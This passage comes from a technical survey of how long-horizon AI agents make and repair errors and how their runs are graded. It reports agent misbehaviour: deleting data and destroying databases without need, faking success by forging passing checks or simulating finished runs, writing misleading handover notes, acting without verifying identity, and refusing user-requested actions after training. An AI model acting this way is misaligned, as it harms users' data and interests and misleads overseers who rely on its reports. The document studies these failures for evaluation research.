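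A mixture of easy and hard runs could produce the jump from 3.0% to 40.4%, which Rahman and colleagues read as the effect of one error on the next. For example, 100 runs of equal length might include 92 in which 1% of steps are wrong and eight in which half are wrong, with errors independent within each run. A step would then be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one. In this example, a wrong step predicts another only because it makes it more likely that the run is a hard one.

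*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, describes two results that give better evidence that errors cause further errors. In an experiment by Sinha and others, putting wrong earlier outputs into a model's record made its later answers less accurate. In a comparison of repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, when one tool call left the usual path, the chance that the next would leave it too rose by 22.7 percentage points. Holding the task fixed rules out the simplest version of the mixture explanation. Neither result shows how much of the jump in the step labels is causal.

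The idea that one failure makes the next more likely dates from the first modern coding agents. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 figures for SWE-agent, an early scaffold, running GPT-4. The agent's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed. Together these figures imply that about 22% of first edits failed, since $1 - 0.22 \times (1 - 0.572) \approx 0.905$. In the terms used here, $e$ was about 22% per edit and $r$ about 57%. The agent was therefore less likely to succeed after a failure, even with several more attempts, than on a single first attempt, which worked about 78% of the time. Part of the reason must be that difficult edits are overrepresented among those that failed once. The model is long out of date, and today's agents surely do better.

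### Correct steps after a mistake

After a wrong step in a software run, the next step is correct about 60% of the time. If a correct step meant that the agent had repaired its mistake, agents would repair almost every mistake quickly, because about 93% of streaks of wrong steps would end within three steps in software runs and within five in terminal runs. Yet agents solved the task in only 19% of the terminal runs with at least one mistake.

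The labelling rule explains the difference, because a step can count as correct while an earlier mistake is still in place. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then lists the directory, the second step is correct but the file is still missing. In the terminal run where the agent built a website in the wrong directory, most of the building steps could have been sensible.

Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs end on a step labelled correct. Some of these runs contain no labelled mistake, so they could only end that way. Among failed runs with at least one labelled mistake, about 72% end on a step labelled correct, based on the shares reported earlier.

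A model of repair has to keep track of the condition of the task, as well as whether the latest step was right.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues describe a model that does this. A run is always in one of three states. It is clean if no mistake is affecting it, contaminated if a mistake is in place but the agent could still fix it, and failed if the damage is beyond repair. At each step:

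- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $\rho$ and fails with probability $b$.
- A failed run stays failed.

With the states in the order clean, contaminated, failed, the chances of moving from each state (row) to each state (column) are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q & 0 \\ \rho & 1-\rho-b & b \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

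Wang and colleagues write $r$ for $\rho$. The new letter avoids a confusion, because $\rho$ is the chance of a repair at each step and $r$ is the chance that the agent ever repairs the error. They are related by

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\rho + b}$$

since contamination ends either in repair or in failure, in the ratio of $\rho$ to $b$.

With $q = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.2$, 97% of runs are clean after one step and 3% are contaminated. After two steps, 94.7% are clean ($0.97 \times 0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.2$), 5.2% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Repeating the calculation gives the right half of this table, and doing the same with $\rho = 0$ gives the left half.

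| Steps | No repair: not failed | No repair: clean | $\rho = 0.2$: not failed | $\rho = 0.2$: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 74% | 97% | 86% |
| 50 | 43% | 22% | 78% | 69% |
| 100 | 11% | 5% | 59% | 53% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 34% | 30% |

With a 20% chance of repair at each step, the agent eventually repairs 80% of its errors. At 100 steps, this raises the share of runs that have not failed from 11% to 59%. At 10 steps, it makes almost no difference, because few contaminated runs have had time to fail.

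Wang and colleagues report that raising the repair chance from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed at 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the share that are clean from about 0.05 to about 0.6. Recalculating from their matrix confirms these figures, giving 0.11 and 0.64 for runs that have not failed and 0.05 and 0.58 for clean runs.

They conclude that survival in this model depends mainly on repair. That is true for the values they chose, which they present as illustrations and did not estimate from runs. Without repair, halving the error chance to 0.015 would raise the share of runs that had not failed by step 100 to only 31%. But the result also depends on $b$. If contamination never led to failure, no run would fail, however poor the agent was at repair.

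The "not failed" column includes both the clean runs and the contaminated runs, in which a mistake is still in place. A thorough final check passes only the clean runs, while a lenient one may pass all the contaminated runs too.

After the first ten steps or so, the version with repair behaves much like the simpler formula. For a run that has not failed yet, the chance of failing at the next step starts at zero, because a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail. That chance climbs to about 0.55% and stays there, close to the simpler formula's 0.6% (0.03 × 0.2). The success curve therefore starts out flat and then decays exponentially.

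A constant repair chance $\rho$ is probably the model's least realistic assumption. In ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found many quick repairs, a few very slow ones, and many errors that agents never repaired. This pattern fits a repair chance that starts high and drops, either because the agent builds more work on the error or because the remaining errors are the difficult ones.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes a way to test assumptions like this on logs. The method automatically sorts steps into states, counts how often one state follows another, and fits a chain that ends in success or failure. It then checks whether the previous step still matters once the current state is known, and whether the fitted chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. On seven simulated agent systems, the chain's predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of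 the actual rates in runs not used to fit it. The method is harder to apply to real agents because it builds states from visible features, such as the tool used or an error code, so it would not distinguish a contaminated run in which every command succeeds from a clean one.

### The half-life debate

Few researchers have labels for individual steps, so most of the argument about error and repair has relied on whole-task success rates. The best-known data come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task took a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a one-parameter curve fits these data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. Ord's model has a constant hazard, which means that a run that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in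 each minute of human working time.

A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, $T_{50}$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should also be 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had measured these lengths as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

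Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The second inference doesn't follow. With repair, the half-life in steps is about $0.69/\bigl(e(1-r)\bigr)$, so a constant hazard is compatible with any repair chance $r$ below 100%, as long as $r$ stays the same throughout the task. An agent with a half-life of 77 steps could be repairing none of its errors or 90% of them. A changing hazard would suggest that $e$ or $r$ changed during the task, but it wouldn't show how high either one is.

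On 4 February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/s)^k\right]$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

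Lower values of $k$ predict more success on long tasks and more failures on very short ones. On a task four times its 50% length, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with $k = 1$, 20% with $k = 0.6$ and 31% with $k = 0.37$. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, although their estimates of the task length at which an agent would reach 99% success differ by a factor of 20.

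The hazard might fall because agents learn their way around the task and get better at catching errors, and people might improve even more. Ord gave another explanation in 2025. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant in every task.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that success decays faster than the simple formula predicts. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in four groups by length, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If the long tasks are treated as four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the short tasks. If the medium tasks are treated as twice as long, the formula predicts $0.535^2$, or 29%,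 but the model completed 12.1%.

Eight of the paper's ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on the long tasks than the same fourth power predicts, so these two examples are not typical. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, but rose to 52.1% on the longest. The powers are also debatable, because tasks that take people 30 to 120 minutes are much more than four times as long as tasks that take them under five minutes.

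Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay to errors that lead to further errors. In the simple formula, such clustering can't speed up the decay, because a run that is already lost can't be lost again. Fast decay can instead come from a delay between error and failure. In the three-state model without repair, 94.5% of runs have not failed at 10 steps. Extrapolating to 100 steps gives $0.945^{10}$, or 57%, but the model gives 11%, because many of the runs that have not failed at step 10 are already contaminated and will fail later. With a lenient final check that passes contaminated runs, success would therefore fall faster than short runs suggest.

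The same model produces the opposite result when the check is strict and agents repair some mistakes. At $\rho = 0.2$, 86% of runs are clean at 10 steps, which extrapolates to 23% at 100 steps. The model's actual figure at 100 steps is 53%, because agents keep returning contaminated runs to the clean state. The direction in which a curve bends may therefore reflect how the benchmark scores runs as much as how the agent behaves.

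### What success curves can identify

In November 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success-by-length curves of the kind METR uses cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. (This is a different Zhao from the lead author of the terminal study.)

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of loss at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. Overall success is 63% at 10 steps, 31% at 50 and 18% at 100. A single curve fitted to these results would show a loss rate of 5.5% at the first step and about 1% after step 50. The rate falls even though the agent is no more reliable at later steps, because the hard tasks have dropped out of the successes and the easy ones determine the rest of the curve.

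Zhao makes this exact for METR's curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% length and $\beta$ sets the steepness. If $\beta$ is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly this curve. Zhao then lets the hazard within each task follow a Weibull shape $k$, and lets difficulty vary between tasks in any way that doesn't depend on their length. Every $k$ from $\beta$ upwards can then produce the same curve. The same holds for a fitted Weibull curve. A fitted value of 0.6 therefore shows only that the value within tasks is 0.6 or more, which leaves a falling, constant or rising hazard all possible.

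More tasks, or more precise measurement, wouldn't help. Running the same task several times would. If differences between tasks cause most of the spread in outcomes, an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed is

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

If $\beta = 0.8$ and the agent succeeds on a task half the time, two runs both succeed 33% of the time for $k = 0.8$, 36% for $k = 1$ and 43% for $k = 2$. The single-run curve is the same in all three cases.

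Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the older release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. The same was true of three of the five models in the newer release that had enough runs from separate batches. But the result disappeared for all ten of the newer release's strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

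Even repeated runs require the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. The drop appeared in four experiments with two models. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in one model and about half in the other.

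Agents' tasks may well break the assumption too. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. They attribute the rise to persistent errors, but the cause could equally be that long tasks begin with harder work.

Data on final outcomes alone usually can't reveal this problem. Zhao proves that even if longer tasks have harder early steps, the outcomes still fit a model in which early steps are equally hard at every task length. Researchers can detect the problem by using tasks of different lengths that start in the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. That would settle how the hazard changes within a task, but it would give only the combined loss rate, $e(1-r)$ in the simple formula, and not the separate rates of error and repair.

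### Data that would show the chance of repair

Researchers need to observe errors and what follows them to separate $r$ from $e$. The three-state model is easy to fit if they label the condition of the task at every step. If agents spend 400 steps in contaminated states, make 80 repairs and lose 20 runs, then $\rho$ is 80/400, or 0.2, and $b$ is 20/400, or 0.05. Runs that end while still contaminated add their steps to the total but count as neither a repair nor a loss, so that an error isn't treated as unrepairable just because the log stops.

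Existing counts of repaired errors provide some of the data needed. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a low repair rate for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on customer service and other tool-use tasks. According to a judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent later recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it recovered from every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. The first rate is per wrong step, which tends to make it lower than a rate per error event.

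Counts from ordinary runs also mix the agent's ability with the difficulty of its errors. Starting several agents from the same damaged state avoids this. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong action and let two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, continue from the resulting state. One version was from before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and the other was from after it. The tasks were FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, and programming over several turns.

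| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained version chose the better action | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an error where it chose the better action | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training made the model no better at ordinary steps, and perhaps slightly worse, but clearly better at continuing after an error. In the simple formula, it raised $r$ without lowering $e$. A success curve would have shown only that the trained model did better. Zhu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank when they allowed fewer turns, and reversed on some tasks, as one would expect if the improvement comes from repairs that take extra steps.

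Success from a damaged state is still not $r$, because the agent has to finish the task after the repair. Running the agent from a matching clean state as well allows a correction. If a repaired run does as well as a clean one, and an unrepaired run always fails, then

$$r = \frac{\text{success rate from the damaged state}}{\text{success rate from the clean state}}$$

In Xiao and colleagues' household tasks, the agent passed 60% of the time after seeing an out-of-date description and 81% of the time without one. This gives an $r$ of about 74% for that error. The true value is lower if some runs passed without a repair.

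Injecting an error into a run measures the chance of repair only for that kind of error. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped bits in models' weights to imitate faulty hardware. When this led to a malformed tool call, agents completed the task in only 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some recovered by noticing that the intended change had not happened, and others by comparing their call with the tool's specification. These rates are low for a mistake that ought to be easy to fix, though the damaged weights may also have hampered the repair.

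An overall $r$ is an average over kinds of error, weighted by how often the agent makes each kind. Snorkel AI's coding agents recovered from 96% of missing permissions and 16% of failed address lookups. At those rates, an agent that made equal numbers of the two errors would have an $r$ of 56%, and one that made nine permission errors for every failed lookup would have an $r$ of 88%, though both recover from each kind equally often. To predict success on real tasks, experimenters therefore have to inject errors in the proportions in which agents make them, or measure each kind separately and weight the results by those proportions.

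## What judging by final success alone hides

An agent gets the same pass mark whether it made no mistakes, quickly repaired several, found a working answer by luck, or did lasting damage along the way. These differences matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a live database, though they may not matter to someone who only wants a bug fixed.

Agent runs that pass the same task can differ widely in quality. Sahoo and colleagues used AgentLens, their method for judging the quality of an agent's work, to score five passing runs on a scale from 0 to 100. In all five, the task was to fix the same bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages.

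| Model | Steps | Score | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 88 | Found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the tests and reviewed the change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 67 | Solved the task but explored more than it needed to |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 33 | Made an edit and stopped without testing it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 32 | Wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the library |
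| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 22 | Read and searched the same code repeatedly without editing it |

The last two rows are odd, because an agent shouldn't be able to fix a bug without changing the code. Either the logs are missing an edit or the final check passed a library that still had the bug.

### How AgentLens grades a run

Sahoo and colleagues started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. AgentLens grades a run in four stages.

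First, a program labels each action by its purpose: exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done. For example, opening a file counts as exploration before the agent edits it, but as verification afterwards. To test this stage, five people and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the program gave the same label for 93.8% of those.

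Next, the program merges several passing runs on the same task, normally five, into a reference graph. If two runs begin with equivalent actions, such as the same search made with different tools, they share a path. Where the agents took different approaches, the graph branches. Each route through it is one known way to pass. The program leaves out the run it is about to score.

It then compares the new run with the graph. With every part on a scale of 0 to 100, the score is

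$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

- $C$ (coverage) is the share of the steps on the closest reference path that the run also contains.
- $H$ (coherence) is high if the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, and low if it goes back or blindly repeats itself.
- $S$ (stage completeness) is the share of the reference's kinds of action that the run matches at least once.
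- $W$ (workflow similarity) measures whether the kinds of action come in a similar order.
- $A$ (alignment) measures whether the individual steps match and come in a similar order.
- $O$ (outcome) is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Finally, the program assigns a tier. Passing runs are Ideal from 70 points, Solid from 47 to just under 70, and Lucky below 47.

Sahoo and colleagues could build references for 47 of the 60 tasks. Of the 1,136 passing runs on these tasks, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). Their totals leave another 253 passing runs ungraded. They say they left out tasks with fewer than five passing runs, but this accounts for at most 52 of the ungraded runs, because the 13 excluded tasks would have at most four each.

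The models differ much more in their share of Lucky Passes than the overall 10.7% suggests:

| Model | Runs passed | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passes | Passes that were Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
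| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |

GPT-4o rises five places, from last by final success to third by quality. The quality ranking covers only the runs that passed, and GPT-4o failed about two-thirds of the time, so this doesn't make it the third-best agent. The quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, so GPT-4o probably doesn't rank third just because it passed only easy tasks, where tidy work is easier too.

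### How far to trust the tiers

Four parts of the score, worth 65 of the 100 points, measure how closely a run resembles other passing runs. An agent that solves the task in an unusual way can therefore get a low score for good work. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it, and tested the fix. The run scored 37, well inside the Lucky tier, because its steps covered only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues classified 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid but unusual solutions. Without those, the Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%.

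The references can also contain poor work, because the only condition for merging a run is that it passed. On 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the available passing runs was Lucky. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from a different selection of runs, 8.3% of passes were Lucky. Excluding Lucky runs from those graphs raised the figure to 9.2%. Poor references therefore have a small effect, but the choice of reference runs can move the result by a couple of percentage points.

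The cutoffs are partly conventional. Sahoo and colleagues chose 70 for reporting purposes. The other cutoff, 47, comes from a pilot study of 278 runs, in which 46.4 best separated passes from failures on a related score with different weights. They rounded that figure up and applied it to the tier score. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a pass that looks like a failure, and it may not have owed anything to luck.

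For the study of repairs, the most important problem is how the method treats going back. It calculates coherence as

$$H = 100 \times \frac{F}{F+B} \times \left(1 - \frac{R}{T}\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of moves forward to another stage, $B$ the number of moves back, $R$ the number of blind retries, and $T$ the number of transitions between steps. An agent that explores, edits and tests has a coherence of 100. Suppose instead that its test fails, so it reads the code again, corrects its edit and passes the second test. It has now made four moves forward and one back, and its coherence is 80. The drop costs the run five points, which could move it from Solid to Lucky, even though the agent did exactly what a careful programmer would do.

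In practice, the method doesn't always penalize repair, and its tiers don't separate runs with repaired mistakes from runs without them. The program found regression loops, in which an agent returns to earlier work, in 47.6% of Ideal runs but only 18.0% of Lucky ones. Ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough, so the agent has more chances to go back. Many Lucky Passes are short runs with little testing and no visible struggle. Blind retries were about equally common in both tiers, but each one wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky runs and 2.7 in Ideal runs.

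In 19 Lucky Passes, the agent made a quick fix and never tested it, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these. Anyone can check the log to see whether an agent ran a test, so this finding is stronger evidence than the exact share of Lucky Passes. That share depends on the tiers, which Sahoo and colleagues assigned automatically, whereas they validated the purpose labels against human judgement.

### Damage in runs that passed

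An untidy run that leaves a correct fix does no harm beyond wasted effort. Rahman and colleagues looked directly for harm in a safety audit of their 2,518 runs. They used a keyword scan to find candidate actions, then had a language model review the whole run and assess whether each action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The main judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Many happened late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources so it could continue.

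Such damage was rare in runs that passed. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of about 1,140 passing runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action. The audit may have missed some cases. It used a keyword scan to find candidates, which is hard to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' report that such a scan alone would miss 77% of the unsafe actions.

Some damage can't be repaired, like the loss of the experiment described earlier. If that agent had deleted only installed software, as happened in another run, it could have reinstalled it. But only a backup or a check before the deletion could have saved the experiment. Skill at repairing mistakes doesn't make an agent any safer in this situation.

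Step labels often miss this kind of harm too. The annotators labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because they judged whether a step leads away from a solution to the task. Clearing a full disk can help solve the task, whatever else it destroys. Auditors therefore have to check for such damage separately from mistakes in the task.

Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success. Some wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose the fake.

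### Successes that broke procedure

Customer service agents often have to follow set procedures as well as reach the right result. An airline, for example, may require an agent to get a customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Cao and colleagues tested whether successful agents followed such procedures in airline and shop tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Three models attempted each task four times, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts.

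A successful run had to meet six further conditions. The agent had to obey the company's rules, describe those rules correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Model and domain | Passed | Passed and met all six conditions | Successes that broke procedure |
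|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral passed more often than Kimi but did worse once procedure counted. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of these tasks, but met the six conditions in all four attempts on only 24%.

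In one GPT-5 run, the final check missed a serious mistake. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The run passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the records unchanged. The colleague could easily have relied on the note and granted compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

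Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. They did not do the same for the successes it had cleared, so this check can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and came out best. It may deserve that result, but an independent judge would have been more convincing.

The six conditions apply to every message and action in a run, so an agent that misquotes a fee and corrects itself in the next message has still broken procedure by the formal definition. The conditions also carry equal weight, so a wrongly stated baggage rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does. The share of successes with a serious, unrepaired violation must therefore be lower than the table suggests, but the paper doesn't include enough detail to estimate how much lower.

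An even stricter standard gives a higher figure. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check runs against them. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received a perfect score on τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. But many of these violations were trivial. Across all of Claude's runs, the most common was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions forbade but which usually harmed nobody. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for remarking that the customer's itinerary now made more sense.

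Not every violation was harmless. In seven cases, another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without first verifying their identity. Checking afterwards would not fully repair this mistake, because the agent would already have acted without authorization.

Counting only forbidden actions gives a much lower figure. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) checked each change that an agent made to the airline's records against fixed written rules, and 10 of 189 successful runs (5%) broke a rule. When a separate program blocked forbidden actions during the run, the figure was 1 in 152. Yu also cites an earlier test in which a different model, Gemma 4 26B, broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful runs (17%).

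The low figures arise because the final check compares the airline's records with the correct ones. A forbidden change usually makes them differ, so outcome grading already catches many forbidden actions. It is much worse at catching violations in what the agent tells the customer, which account for a large part of those that Cao and colleagues found. The three papers also tested different agents, but much of the range from 5% to 83% must come from their choice of rules.

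### The case for grading outcomes alone

Once someone has written tests for the final result, a computer can apply them to thousands of runs. Labelling runs by hand is much slower and more expensive. Language models can reduce this cost. AgentPex, for example, makes about nine model calls and costs about two cents per run. But models are still unreliable at finding mistakes in long runs.

Outcomes are also easier to agree on. Two people who run the same tests on the same code should get the same result, whereas careful annotators can disagree about which step was the first mistake. An automatically applied rule can still be wrong. In Yu's training runs on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, 71 of 570 successes contained an action that the rules forbade. In 26 of those 71, the user had asked for the forbidden action.

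Perhaps the best reason to grade outcomes is that it leaves agents free to choose their methods. An agent may find a better solution than its designers expected, and a grader that compares that solution with earlier ones may mark the improvement as an error. Agents trained to score well on such a comparison might learn to make their work look orderly, for instance by running unnecessary tests.

Process scores are also poor substitutes for the final check. In a random pair of one passing and one failing run, the combined AgentLens score ranks the passing run higher about 77% of the time. Sharma and colleagues used one of AgentPex's main checks to predict failure, and at the threshold they report, it flagged only 48% of the failed runs. They conclude that such checks complement outcome grading, because a transcript alone may not show whether the database ended in the correct state.

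Final checks can also be wrong and fail good work. In another τ-bench run, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow. The agent refused, then offered her a new booking, which the rules permitted, and she accepted. The simulated conversation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the check required the records to stay unchanged.

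Better final checks would reduce the need to grade the process. The loss of the experiment, for example, was part of the final state of the machine, but the benchmark didn't test for it. Comparing the files before and after the run would have exposed the missing directory. A check could also compare the agent's last messages with the company's records. But no check of the final state can reveal wasted effort, a risk that happened to do no harm, or a mistake that the agent repaired.

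### When the process matters

The case for examining the process is clearest when an agent can take irreversible actions. A check at the end of the run comes too late to prevent the loss of the only copy of a file or a payment to the wrong person, so it is more useful to inspect such actions before the agent takes them. A program can do this by blocking certain commands or asking a person to approve them, without grading the rest of the run.

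A pass mark also hides how much a run cost. Lucky Passes in which the agent made a quick, untested fix used about 34,000 tokens on average (tokens are short pieces of text, the unit by which providers charge for model use), while those with excessive exploration used about 1.4 million. In one of these, GPT-4.1 used 2.6 million tokens to fix a single line. It had run the tests successfully by step 43 but continued for another 57 steps, mostly rereading the same directories. Developers can measure cost by counting tokens, without judging individual steps. But a low cost is not a sign of good work, since the cheapest Lucky Passes were the ones without any testing.

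The process matters more when the final check is weak. If a project's tests cover only half of a bug, a record of what the agent changed may show whether it fixed the other half. If a scientific task has no automatic check, the record may be the only evidence that the agent calculated its result rather than inventing it.

Reading an agent's steps can also help when it has made several attempts and nobody yet knows which is right. Rahman and colleagues used their small model, trained to find first mistakes, to choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The attempts it chose passed 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

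Developers often train new models on successful runs. If they select runs only by whether they passed, they treat all of them as equally good examples. Sahoo and colleagues suggest selecting successful runs by quality instead, but they have not measured whether this produces better agents. Measuring it would require training one copy of a model on the selected runs and another on the same number of randomly chosen successful runs.

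Yu's results suggest that filtering out successful runs that broke rules may achieve little by itself. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 37.2% of runs before training. Training on its own successful runs reduced this to 30.8%, and keeping only the successes that obeyed the rules reduced it to 28.8%. The large improvement, to 10.3%, came when Yu also used rule-breaking runs as examples of what to avoid. Part of that improvement came from the agent avoiding legitimate actions. On the travel tasks, the share of runs that completed the user's task fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and the agent stopped creating calendar events even when the user asked for them.

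Selecting only tidy successes for training could also remove examples of repair. A model may learn more about recovery from a run in which an agent breaks something, notices and fixes it than from one in which nothing goes wrong. Developers who filter runs by quality would therefore need to distinguish sound repairs from aimless retrying, and to test the trained model on tasks where it is likely to make mistakes.

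## How to tell recovery ability from apparent robustness

An agent that passes despite a mistake may look robust without having recovered from the mistake. Recovery ability is an agent's chance of returning from a damaged state to one from which it can complete the task. That chance depends on how hard the damage is to repair and what feedback the agent gets. The same agent may almost always recover from a missing file permission identified in an error message, but almost never from a forgotten requirement if it gets no message about it. A recovery rate therefore means little without a description of the damage and the feedback.

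### Other ways to pass after a mistake

A run can pass without any repair because the mistake was harmless. For example, an agent may save a wrong figure in a notes file that it never opens again. In ReInBench, about a fifth of the runs in which agents repaired none of their errors still completed the task. To test whether a mistake was harmless, experimenters can restore the state just after it and replay the remaining actions of a successful run without adding a correction. If the task still passes, the mistake didn't need repair.

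Sometimes the damage goes away without the agent's help, as when a website that was down comes back. Experimenters can check for this by leaving the damaged state alone for as long as the agent took to recover and seeing whether the problem disappears. The scaffold may also retry a failed request automatically. This counts as a repair, but it is weak evidence of the model's own ability to recover. Running the same model with retries switched off would show how much it depends on them.

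An agent can also find the right action by trying every option, such as clicking each of a menu's eight items in turn, without understanding what went wrong. This kind of search doesn't depend on detailed feedback, so experimenters could test for it by restarting the agent from the same state many times and replacing the error message with a bare "failed" in half of the restarts. Similar success rates in both halves would suggest that the agent wasn't using the message's details.

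The final check may also have missed the damage, as in the Lucky Passes where the tests covered only part of a bug. Exposing this requires a second check written for the particular damage, such as one that tests whether the deleted file is back or the customer has the right refund figure.

An agent's silence doesn't support any of these explanations, because agents often repair mistakes without mentioning them.

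### Two agents with the same pass rate

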